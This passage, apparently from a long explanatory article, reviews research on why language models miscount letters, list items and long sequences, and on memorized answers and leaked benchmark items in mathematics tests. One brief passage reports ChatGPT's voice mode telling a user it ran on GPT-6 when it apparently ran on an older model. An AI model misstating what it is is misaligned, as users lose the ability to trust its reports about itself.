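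Mohsenvand's system, *Sketchpad*, avoids the problem by limiting the model's input. A small program gives Qwen3.5-0.8B three cells of a worksheet at a time. The model returns a digit, a carry and the next operation, and the program writes them down and moves on. Only 2,446 different inputs are possible, so Mohsenvand checked them all, and the model got every one right. If the surrounding program is also correct, every answer will be correct, however long the numbers are. The system solved all 220 problems, while the same model solved at most 23 on its own.

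An early version of the added arithmetic training lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test by 16.4 points. The final design allows the added training to be switched off, which restores the original model. A version that learned to call up the worksheet during ordinary conversation stayed within 2 points of the original on following instructions but lost 5.8 points on new grade-school word problems.

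## Letter counting and other failures linked to tokens

Tokens cause some errors in long sums because they can misalign the digits. They are also the usual explanation for a model's mistakes about the letters in a word. The standard example is from 2024, when GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, would count only two R's in "strawberry".

On this account, the model miscounts letters because it receives a word like "strawberry" as one token or a few pieces, such as "straw" and "berry", rather than as letters. How the word is split depends on the tokenizer and on what comes just before the word. Similarly, someone who hears a word spoken can count its letters only by knowing how to spell it.

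### What a token hides

Cutting a word into tokens does not destroy any information about its letters. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proves that letter counts simply add up. If a text consists of the tokens z₁ to zₙ, and #(z) is the number of R's in a token, then

#(text) = #(z₁) + #(z₂) + … + #(zₙ)

"Straw" has one R and "berry" has two, so "strawberry" has three. The list of tokens is finite, so a model could in principle store the letter counts of every token and add the counts for the tokens in a word. GPT-3 could already add numbers this small without writing out the steps.

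Other questions about letters require more information than counting does. To find the position of the last R in "strawberry", counting from zero as programmers do, a model needs the length of "straw", which is 5, and the position of the last R in "berry", which is 3, giving 5 + 3 = 8. To write the word backwards, it needs the complete spelling of both tokens and has to reverse the order of the tokens, giving "yrreb" and then "warts". A model that has learned which letters a token contains, but not the order of those letters, could therefore count letters and still fail at the other two tasks.

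### How models learn to spell

A model has to learn how its tokens are spelled from text that rarely describes their spelling. *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues, 2025) points out that writers have no reason to say which letters are in a word, since readers can see them. The sentences around "strawberry" therefore contain almost no information about its spelling. The few clues are indirect, such as misspellings and words in capitals, which the tokenizer splits differently.

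The researchers trained small transformers on an artificial language to study how this learning happens. Every word was a single token made of four, six or eight random letters, and the vocabulary ranged from 256 to 32,768 words. The 19 training tasks used sentences of 16 words. Seven tasks dealt with whole words and twelve dealt with individual letters, for example by removing a letter, swapping letters or writing the sentence backwards.

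Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose suddenly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or the words were longer. Cosma and colleagues explain this with percolation theory, which describes how scattered links join up into a connected network once there are enough of them. In this case the links are between tokens and their letters, and a model has to learn more of them when the vocabulary is larger.

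The researchers also built a version with a small extra module that supplies the letters of each token alongside the token itself. This is how many training steps the models needed before they began to succeed at the letter tasks, with 8,192 four-letter words:

| Parameters in the main model | Ordinary model | With letter module |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | more than 750,000 | 77,000 |
| 45 million | 180,000 | 53,000 |
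| 150 million | 81,000 | 20,000 |

Tokens clearly made spelling slow to learn. The small ordinary model never learned to spell when given sentences from Wikipedia and the tokenizers of GPT-2 and LLaMA 2. But larger models learned much sooner, and the leading chatbots are far larger than any model in this experiment. Despite the paper's title, none of the 19 tasks involved counting, so the results do not explain why GPT-4o miscounted the R's.

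### Whether tokens explain counting errors

*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) tested counting directly, with four kinds of question about 175,000 strings of four to ten characters taken from ordinary text. Seven models, the newest from late 2024, had to reply with only a number.

| Question | Example | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does a letter occur? | "s" in "mississippi": 4 | 77.3% | 89.5% |
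| How many different letters are there? | "balloon": 5 | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Where does a letter first occur? | "e" in "cheese": 2 | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Where does a letter last occur? | "n" in "cinnamon": 7 | 32.4% | 63.1% |

The number of tokens in a word made hardly any difference to whether its letters were counted correctly, though it should make a clear difference if tokens were the main obstacle. Uzan and Pinter calculated the correlation between a correct answer and various properties of the word, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. For counting a letter, the average correlation was −0.05 for the number of tokens, −0.21 for word length, and −0.31 for the number of times the letter appeared. Even the last of these accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in correctness. "Strawberry" has ten letters, as many as any string in the test, and three R's,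 so by both length and letter count it is harder than a typical question of its kind.

Guessing may partly explain the effect of the true count. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model that always answered "1" would do quite well. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, April 2026) removed this advantage by giving open models with two to nine billion parameters 10,000 counting questions in which the answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The base versions of Qwen and Gemma answered "1" most of the time, and the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. CharBench's average of 77% therefore probably overstates how well the weaker models could count.

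Datta and colleagues then looked for the correct count inside the models. They used linear probes, simple formulas fitted to a model's internal numbers, and tested them on words not used in the fitting. The probes recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time in most layers at the last token of the word, even when the model went on to give a wrong answer. They did less well at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer.

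The researchers next converted the internal numbers at each layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. The correct answer became less likely in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer made the habitual answer, "1", about 30% more probable. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the correct count and then suppress it.

The evidence that the models compute the right count is weaker than the evidence that their last layers shift toward a habitual answer. A probe learns from thousands of labeled words, so it may do part of the counting itself, using information about letters that the model never turned into a count. The shift in the last layers doesn't depend on the probes. The researchers also argue that larger models would not fix the problem, because their models with seven to nine billion parameters did no better than those with two or three billion,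 but that range is narrow. CharBench includes a task where always answering "1" would be useless, counting the different letters in a word, and GPT-4o got it right 65.5% of the time, against 30.6% for Mistral-7B.

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, ran the most direct test of whether models miscount letters because tokens hide them. They separated the letters of 500 words with dashes, spaces or commas, and in another test fed words to the models one letter per token. If hidden letters were the problem, accuracy should have risen, but it stayed about the same or fell. Xu and Ma said this refuted the token explanation.

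That goes too far, because the separators may themselves cause errors. Uzan and Pinter object that they make the input longer and unlike the models' training text, and a model may count badly because it has seldom seen words spelled out this way. The experiment does show that making the letters visible is not enough to make a model count them correctly. *State Stream Transformer (SST)*, a 2025 paper on a modified transformer, reports an example of this failure in the unmodified model. Asked to work step by step, the model correctly wrote S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y, then wrote that there was one R, and then answered 2.

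### Positions, reversals and 9.11

Tokens explain errors about the position of a letter better than errors in counting. GPT-4o's accuracy on both position questions correlated most strongly with the length of the token that contained the letter (about −0.25), with more mistakes on longer tokens. This pattern would be expected if the model had learned roughly which letters a token contains but not exactly where they are. The correlation is weak, though, and other properties correlated more strongly with accuracy for some models. CharBench included no reasoning models, so its low scores on positions are weak evidence of what leading models can do in 2026 when they spell the word out first.

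Spelling backwards and swapping letters also depend on the exact order of letters inside each token, and Cosma and colleagues' small models learned both late. Tokens are a plausible main cause of failures on these tasks, but a model that can spell a word may still be unable to reverse it in one go, because it has to recall and reorder the letters at the same time. Writing out the steps lets it do these one at a time. When one user told GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early chatbot model, to spell out the fragment "riedenheit", number its letters and then list them in reverse, it correctly produced "tiehnedeir".

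More recent evidence on letter order is patchy. The test *SyntaxBench* (October 2026) includes a palindrome task, in which a model must decide whether a string reads the same in both directions. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B did worse on it with its thinking mode switched on than with it off. Extra reasoning therefore does not always help, even on a task that a careful letter-by-letter comparison would settle.

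The comparison of 9.11 with 9.9 became a popular test in July 2024, when users found that several leading chatbots called 9.11 the larger number. Tokens may contribute to this error, because a tokenizer that groups digits presents the part after the decimal point as "11" in one number and "9" in the other, and 11 is larger than 9. But schoolchildren, who see every digit, make the same mistake when they read the digits after the decimal point as a whole number. In software versions and book sections, 9.11 does come after 9.9, so a model that has read a great deal of such text may be following the wrong convention rather than misreading the digits.

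A model that can write out its reasoning can compare 9.9 and 9.11 in one step by rewriting 9.9 as 9.90, since 90 hundredths are more than 11. The leading models of late 2026 multiply 20-digit numbers without error, so they should be able to do this easily. But a correct answer to the original question is weak evidence that a model can compare decimals, because a single pair of numbers is easy to memorize.

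### Spelling the word out, and reasoning models

The simplest remedy for miscounted letters is to have the model write out the word one letter at a time. Each letter then becomes its own token, and the model can keep a running count in the text. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached the right answer for "strawberry" when told to put one letter on each line and count the R's as it went, although it attached the first count to the wrong letter.

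Xu and Ma found that GPT-4o got 82.4% of letter counts right when asked directly and close to 100% when told to reason first. Eight open models scored between 27.2% and 60.8% when asked directly, and all of them improved with reasoning. The failed S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y example shows that the method still depends on the model counting correctly, which stronger models do more reliably.

Reasoning models made this the default. OpenAI released the first of them, o1, in September 2024. Press reports that summer had given its code name as "Strawberry", and the launch material included a cipher that decodes to a sentence about the three R's in "strawberry". The cipher is good evidence that OpenAI knew about the failure and was happy to joke about it, but neither it nor the code name is evidence that the company used dedicated data or a dedicated reward to train o1 to count letters. OpenAI's known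 focus was on mathematics and programming.

Letter counting could have improved as a by-product of that focus, but Xu and Ma's results show that this does not happen automatically. The mathematics and programming models they tested in 2024 counted letters no better than the general models they were built from. Those models had extra training on mathematical text and code, but unlike o1, they did not habitually reason at length before answering.

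Letter counting is a doubtful case of quick collapse, even though Claude's counting instruction is evidence that developers targeted it. When the jokes began, GPT-4o, the model that made the question famous, was already right more than four times out of five, and almost always right when it reasoned. The change over the following year was mainly that chatbots started to write out their steps without being told to.

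*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in November 2025, small changes to the question could still make ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini answer incorrectly. Gemini, for instance, failed when the question had an extra R in "strawberry" and a confusing remark in parentheses. These examples were selected from a few attempts to fool the models, so they show that errors still occurred but not how often.

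By late 2026 some models of moderate size could do simple letter tasks without written reasoning. In SyntaxBench, Google's Gemma 4 31B did equally well with thinking on and off in four tasks where its scores were close to perfect. DeepSeek-R1-32B, which always reasons, reached 99.4% on a task about the letters in words after seeing four solved examples. These tasks are easier than finding letter positions or spelling words backwards.

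### Changing the tokens, and running code

Another approach is to let the model see inside its tokens during training. Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *StochasTok*, do this by splitting some tokens at random:

1. The ordinary tokenizer cuts the text into tokens.
2. A program picks a token at random and, if possible, replaces it with two shorter tokens from the same vocabulary that spell the same text.
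3. The program repeats this a set number of times, by default once for every ten tokens in the text.

The word "example" might then appear as one token in one place and as "exam" and "ple" in another. From many such splits, the model can learn how its tokens relate to one another and to single letters. Because the vocabulary stays the same, developers can start using the method partway through training and stop later.

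Sims and colleagues trained a model with 50 million parameters in this way and then fine-tuned it on six kinds of word puzzle, such as which of four words has the most N's or which one ends in "ad". It quickly reached almost perfect accuracy. The same model trained with ordinary tokens did not reach high accuracy, even with the same fine-tuning. The skill also carried over to puzzles with longer word fragments than those in the fine-tuning data, so the first model had learned more than the answers to known examples.

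The method also worked on models that had already been trained. After 30,000 ordinary training steps, 2,000 more with random splitting made the puzzles learnable. Sims and colleagues got similar gains with GPT-2 and with a 275-million-parameter model. This is strong evidence that ordinary tokens hold small models back on such puzzles. But all of these models were far smaller than commercial chatbots, and companies do not say whether they use random splitting.

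Fine-tuning on counting questions alone gives a much narrower improvement. Xu and Ma raised Llama 3's accuracy at counting a given letter from 34.6% to 70.4% by training it on that task. The same training lowered its accuracy at counting all the letters in a word from 74.6% to 64.4%, and at counting the distinct letters from 57.8% to 35.0%.

When a model can run code, counting letters takes one line of Python. Xu and Ma found that programming models failed the counting tasks when simply asked the question but solved them when told to write code. Running code removes the need to process individual letters, but a model can still write the wrong program, especially for more complicated tasks. *StringLLM* (2024) tested small open models on a range of string operations by having them write code to compute the answers. On random strings they got only 14% to 22% right. Fine-tuning raised this to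 between 67% and 74%, with little effect on general knowledge and reasoning.

### Counting when nothing is hidden

If hidden letters were the whole problem, models would have no trouble counting things that they receive as separate tokens. They do have trouble.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times. Each "apple" was one token. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B always answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14. The two larger Qwen models answered correctly. Adding commas between the space-separated words corrected the answers of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

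As in the study of letter counts, probes found the correct number inside models that answered wrongly. Venkatesh traced the wrong answer to specific blocks of calculation late in each network. Switching off the main block changed the answer, which is stronger evidence of cause than a probe provides. The experiment used models with at most seven billion parameters and a very artificial list, but it rules out spelling as the cause of these mistakes.

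*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, September 2026) tested seven open models on more ordinary lists. Each model had to count the items in a bracketed list of three to fifteen words and return only an integer. The models failed in different ways. Qwen2.5-32B was right every time on lists of ten common words but only 5% of the time on lists of eleven, because it tended to replace an odd number with a nearby even one. Llama 3.1 70B usually gave too low a number, while OLMo 2 32B tended to give one of a few mid-range numbers.

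If tokenization explains counting failures, items split into more tokens should be harder to count. To test this, the researchers replaced the words with random strings, which had about four times as many tokens. Every model did better, by 7 to 24 percentage points. This is evidence against the prediction, but it doesn't show that extra tokens help, because the random strings were also easier to tell apart, which may have improved the scores.

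When a model answered wrongly, probes again recovered the right number in 85% to 96% of cases. But a fix that helped some models did little for another. Reversing and halving the output of one late block corrected 20% to 25% of the odd-number mistakes in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which made the same kind of mistake. Even in Qwen2.5-32B, when tested across all lengths, the change corrected 84 answers but made 182 right ones wrong.

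### Where exact counting stops

*Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) tested 126 versions of language models on much longer sequences. Each was shown a row of identical letters, such as "a, a, a", and asked to give the number of items as a single integer, without using tools.

The test starts with 16 rows of random length, all within 20% of a central length L = 32. If xₖ is the true length of row k and x̂ₖ is the model's answer, the average error relative to L is

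E(L) = (1/16) · Σ |x̂ₖ − xₖ| / L

If E(L) is below 5%, the test moves on to longer rows. Otherwise, it narrows down the length at which the model stops being reliable. Because the lengths vary, a model cannot pass by always giving the same number.

The models were typically exact up to a certain length and then went badly wrong, rather than becoming gradually less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, gave correct answers until it suddenly began to answer 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when the true number was far from any of these. Across all the models, 500 was the most common wrong answer. About 5% of replies contained no usable number.

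Dai and Fan examined the internal state of Gemma 3 27B, which made its first mistake at 27 items. A simple measure of that state rose steadily with the number of items up to that point, but the pattern disappeared beyond it, so the model appears to lose the count itself on long rows. With the shorter lists, probes could still find the right count behind a wrong answer, which suggests that the trouble there lies in outputting the number.

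Dai and Fan leave the cause open. The way attention works probably contributes. An attention head takes a weighted average of the tokens it reads, and the average of identical items is the same however many there are. A head can get around this by including one token that differs, such as the marker at the start of the text. With equal weights and n identical items, that token's share of the average is 1/(n + 1). Going from 10 items to 11 changes the share by about 0.0076, but going from 100 to 101 changes it by only about 0.0001, so the signal gets harder to read as the row grows. This cannot be the complete explanation, because models also have position labels, and it would not produce Qwen's tendency toward even numbers.

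Reasoning made surprisingly little difference. A later version of the study, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), gives these limits for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Items, thinking off | Items, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 117 | 115 |

Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5.3 Codex reached 210 items without thinking, more than twice as many as the later GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no public sign that any developer has worked on long counting, so the weakness looks neglected rather than hard to fix.

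Dai and Fan's statement that all language models are incapable of basic counting is too strong, because their results apply only to models that have no tools and are told to give a bare number. A model with a Python interpreter can count thousands of items exactly, and asking for a single integer discourages a model from showing its working. Few people could count 150 identical letters at a glance either, but they could do it by pointing at each letter or marking off groups of ten.

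The objection is less convincing for the models that had thinking switched on, because they could have numbered the items before replying. They may have gained little because numbering a row of identical letters is harder for a model than it sounds. To copy the row out as "a1, a2, a3", the model has to know at every step which letter comes next and when it has reached the last one, and it can't tell its place from letters that are all the same. Keeping its place is easier in a long sum because the digits vary. In Mohsenvand's test, the leading models of October 2026 kept their place through most sums of 300 or more digits.

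The limit remains even when the material is varied. Dai and Fan also asked models to count records in which a key word matched a word inside nested brackets, and the best model was reliable up to 416 matches. That is enough for many everyday purposes, but a chatbot without tools may confidently give a round number that is wrong by hundreds when asked to count the entries in a long file.

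## Fixing one question versus fixing the ability

When a chatbot that used to find two R's in "strawberry" starts finding three, its developers may have improved its letter counting or fixed only that question. The correct answer looks the same either way, so finding out which they did requires testing the chatbot with a different word or under different conditions.

### Four ways a failure can disappear

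- **Memorized answer.** The model has learned that "three" goes with this question. Developers can put the answer into the training data on purpose, but a famous question also gets there without their help, because people write about it online and later models train on what they wrote.
- **Added instruction.** The developers leave the model alone and add a line to the system prompt, telling it how to handle questions of this kind.
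- **Learned procedure.** Training has taught the model a method, such as spelling out the word and numbering its letters.
- **Tool call.** The model writes a line of code, and ordinary software does the counting.

In the pure cases, each predicts a different pattern of results:

| Reason for the correct answer | Slightly changed question | No written reasoning | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized answer | wrong | right | right |
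| Added instruction | right, if the instruction covers it | often wrong, if the instruction asks for steps | right |
| Learned procedure | right | right only if the model can do the steps internally | right |
| Tool call | right | usually right | back to the old failure rate |

A memorized answer fixes only one question. The other three fixes can improve the ability in general, though an added instruction works only where the system prompt is present.

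Real models combine memorized answers with general ability. A model that has memorized the answer for "strawberry" may also count the letters of other words correctly nine times out of ten. A memorized answer can cause a mistake if the model still gives it after someone has altered the question.

### Strawberry, blueberry and cranberry

On August 7, 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5, the sociologist Kieran Healy asked it how many times the letter b appears in "blueberry". GPT-5 answered three, and repeated this when Healy objected. One of Healy's students asked the same question and got the correct answer, two.

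The following week Max Woolf, who writes the blog minimaxir, tested ten models more systematically. He asked each model the question repeatedly, with default settings and no added instructions, and used another model to extract the number from each reply. On "strawberry", nine of the ten models were right in all 100 trials. The exception was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which sometimes answered two or four.

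Woolf then ran 274 trials with "blueberry". Most models again had perfect scores, but GPT-5 Chat, the conversational version of GPT-5, was often wrong. In one reply it listed the word three times, with an extra b in the last copy, and counted one b for each. Many of its correct replies began with "three" and changed to "two" after spelling the word out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that GPT-5 seemed "way dumber" at launch because of a fault in the software that assigns questions to its different versions. That fault cannot explain these results, because Woolf called GPT-5 Chat directly.

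Woolf suspected that the companies had put the strawberry question into their training data. This fits GPT-5 Chat well, since it was perfect on "strawberry" and poor on "blueberry". It fits the other models less well, because most of them passed on "blueberry" too, and that word had been famous for only a few days, too short a time for anyone to have trained them on it. A general fix is more likely for these models, although one extra word is weak evidence. GPT-5 Chat may also have had unusual trouble with "blueberry" and would have managed most other words.

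On April 28, 2026, ChatGPT's official X account announced that the chatbot could "at long last" count the R's in "strawberry". Users soon found that it failed on "cranberry", which also has three. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) describes a user's screenshot of ChatGPT finding only one. TechRadar's reporter tried both words with GPT-5.5 and got three for "strawberry" but two for "cranberry". 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many 'R's are in 'strawberry'* reports that ChatGPT answered "1" for "cranberry" several times.

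Both outlets suggested that OpenAI might have hard-coded the answer to this particular question, but their only evidence was the failures themselves. A model could also have learned the answer from ordinary training text, after two years of articles about the strawberry question. ChatGPT had not simply learned to answer "three" whenever someone asks about R's in the name of a berry, because that would have given the right answer for "cranberry" too.

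The announcement is also a poor guide to when the failure disappeared. Eight months earlier, all three GPT-5 versions in Woolf's test had answered the strawberry question correctly every time. The same announcement said that ChatGPT could now solve the "car wash problem", which asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In single trials, 9to5Google got the right answer, but TechRadar's reporter was still told to walk.

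A repair to a company's best model may not reach all of its products. In September 2026, a widely shared video showed ChatGPT's voice mode counting three e's in "seventeen", which has four. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User*, reports that the voice mode said it was running on GPT-6. According to an OpenAI employee, it was running on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to a stronger model but had not done so. The voice mode had spelled the word aloud correctly before giving the wrong count, so the error did not occur because the letters were hidden from the model.

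### The counting instruction in Claude's prompt

Anthropic's published system prompts show how the company handled the same failure. The prompt for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet said that Claude could count letters or words accurately only by writing a number after each one. When asked for a count in a long text, Claude was to explain that it could only estimate unless it wrote out and numbered every item. The prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, kept only the instruction to number each letter before answering, and the prompts for the Claude 4 models, released that May, dropped it.

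The technology writer Drew Breunig (2025) calls such lines hot-fixes, a programmer's term for quick, temporary repairs. Breunig infers that training had replaced this one by Claude 4, but Anthropic's page gives no reason for the change. The strawberry question is the only counting question Breunig mentions trying on Claude 4, and the model could have answered it from memory without being able to count letters.

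Woolf's test offers some independent support. Woolf used the Claude models through a programming interface, where Anthropic's published prompts do not apply. In the replies that Woolf quotes, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 spelled out "blueberry" letter by letter before counting, and Sonnet 4 numbered all nine letters. The models were doing what the old instruction had asked for, but without being told to and with a word that was not yet famous, so they had evidently learned a procedure. It is unknown whether Anthropic trained them specifically to count letters or they picked up the habit from training on other problems.

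Another line in the 3.7 prompt, which Breunig also counts as a hotfix, addressed memorized answers by having Claude quote every condition of a classic puzzle before solving it, in case the puzzle was a new variant. According to the 3.5 prompt, Claude sometimes overlooked small changes to well-known puzzles and got them wrong as a result.

### Rewritten mathematics problems

Researchers check mathematical ability similarly, by replacing well-known problems with new or altered ones. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, has been public since 2021, so models may have been trained on its test questions.

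For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. They matched the new problems to the old ones in the number of steps and the size of the answers. When they hid one new problem among four old ones, people picked it out 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. People working under a time limit solved about as many new problems as old ones.

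Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Almost every version of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did worse, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions also tended to have larger drops, which suggests they had partly memorized those questions.

But memorization accounted for only a small part of the scores. Phi-2 lost 6% and still solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop. Its developers probably didn't keep test questions from their largest model alone, so Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test.

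In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) instead turned 100 existing GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. In a harder test, they added a clause that looked relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

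The table gives the percentage of problems that four of the 25 models solved:

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

The scores for new names and numbers do not support Mirzadeh and colleagues' broad conclusion that language models imitate solutions from their training data instead of reasoning. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, and several other drops are small enough to be chance. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, solved 88% of the 100 original problems, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 80% to 93%. Its 82.1% on the altered versions falls within that range. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) tested each model separately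 and found that only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the altered problems, while one did significantly better. When they compared groups of models, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

They also pointed out that some altered problems had larger numbers. One original problem involves 62 toys, but its template sets the total between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That gap is nearly as large as the model's whole drop, although it comes from a single template.

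Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who really understands a problem should solve every version of it, so answers should not be treated as weighted coin tosses. They also deny that arithmetic errors explain the drop. When Gemma 2 9B wrote out its solutions, 98.9% of its equations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered problems. If a typical solution has four equations, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 percentage points (0.989⁴ ≈ 95.7%, 0.983⁴ ≈ 93.4%), while the total drop was 8. Arithmetic errors therefore probably explain some of Gemma's decline, but not most of it.

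In a later study, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models and found a significant change in eight. They had answers to each question, so they could account for differences in difficulty. The altered problems contained larger numbers overall, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight models. In five of the eight, the effect also disappeared under each of four other prompt formats, two of which had the model write Python code. The remaining weakness is modest and limited to a few small models from 2024 or earlier.

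The result with irrelevant clauses is harder to dismiss, because every model did significantly worse when they were added. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test on GPT-4o and two newer models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the test problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. Scores again fell sharply. But when GPT-5.5 checked the clauses, it judged only 117 to be irrelevant. A reasonable reader might have taken the others into account, such as a remark that some of a basketball player's three-point baskets were later ruled to be two-pointers. On the problems with the 117 irrelevant clauses, the models lost between 0 and 2 percentage points, a drop small enough to be chance.

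This result applies not only to newer models but also to GPT-4o, in the version that was current when *GSM-Symbolic* came out. The weakness therefore did not collapse between 2024 and 2026, and at least for GPT-4o, much of it may never have existed. Some of the original failures were real mistakes, however. When asked what a shopper should pay now, o1-preview took off 10% because prices had been 10% lower last year. The new test also has a weak point, since a second model that checked the clauses kept 36% of them rather than 12%, but the drops were indistinguishable from zero with either selection.

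### Leaked test items

Checking whether a model can recite a test is a more direct way to detect memorization than rewriting the problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, and let them continue the text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining 40% word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and it answered 53.6% correctly without having seen the whole question. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% of the problems word for word and answered 2.4% correctly.

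On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered 2% of them. The contrast with its MATH-500 results is hard to explain unless MATH-500 had leaked into Qwen's training data, probably through copies on public websites. Using problems from contests held after a model's training avoids this kind of leak.

The leak matters for research on reinforcement learning because much of it used Qwen2.5. Other researchers had reported that even random rewards raised Qwen's score on MATH-500, though they did little for Llama. Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. Random rewards might have helped Qwen recall leaked answers, or Qwen might have been so good at mathematics that almost any training brought its ability out. To decide between them, they generated arithmetic expressions that could not have been in the training data. Qwen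 improved steadily on these when rewarded for correct answers, did not improve reliably with random rewards, and quickly got worse when rewarded for wrong answers.

Wu and colleagues take this as proof that the leak caused the strange gains. The evidence for the leak is very strong, but the argument about rewards is incomplete, because long calculations with fractions and powers are a different task from competition problems, and a model's hidden ability might show on one but not the other. Their own results suggest that prompt format also contributed to the gains. The Qwen base models scored much lower when the prompt used the standard chat format, and much of the apparent gain from training came from getting used to that format.

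After a leak, the score can't show either way whether a model can solve the problems by itself. But recitation can't explain the leading models' perfect results on random 20-digit products.

### How to judge a fix

Suppose a developer announces that a model no longer miscounts the R's in "strawberry", and a tester asks the question 100 times without seeing a mistake. If the model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is

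(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

For p = 3% this is 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048. A model with a failure rate above 3% would make at least one mistake in 100 trials more than 95% of the time, so the tester can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. In general, after n trials without a failure, the tester can be about as confident that the rate is below 3/n. For Woolf's 274 trials with "blueberry", which had no failures, that limit is about 1.1%.

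That limit applies to one question in one wording. If the model has memorized the answer, a tester would learn nothing about other words from even a million more trials. Suppose a model always gets "strawberry" right but miscounts one in five similar words. If the tester asks about ten new words, once each, the model has an 11% chance of getting them all right (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). With twenty new words, the chance is about 1%. Asking twenty different questions is therefore a much better test of the repair than repeating the famous one 100 times.

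The new words should be about as hard as the old one, or a drop in the score could just mean that they are harder. "Forerunner" and "terrorized" match "strawberry" well because both have ten letters and three R's. The list also needs words with one, two or four of the letter, because otherwise a model that always answered "three" would pass. If the tester draws 100 such words at random and the model gets all of them right, the 3% limit applies to the whole group they were drawn from.

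The tester can find out how the developer fixed the problem by repeating the list without tools, then without written reasoning, and then through the programming interface, without the app's system prompt. If the model fails only the last test, for example, the fix was probably an instruction in that prompt.

A list of new questions is useful only until developers train on it. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private for this reason and promised to publish it by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Letter-counting tests don't need to be kept private, because a tester can pick new words from a dictionary, or make up strings of letters, for every test.

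## Competition problems with a short final answer

Good mathematics problems are harder to produce than letter-counting questions, but school competitions supply new ones every year. Many have a single number as the answer, which a program can check, so researchers have long used them to measure how well models reason.

### MATH and the AIME

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Each has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. In one problem, Tom has six marbles: one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow ones. The task is to count the different pairs he can pick. He can take two yellow marbles, which makes one pair, or two marbles of different colors, which makes six more, so the answer is 7.

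The model has to put its final answer in a marked box. A program compares the contents of the box with the correct answer, ignoring spaces and treating 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. It does not check the rest of the solution, so a model that simply added the four colors to the three yellow marbles would also get 7 and receive full credit.

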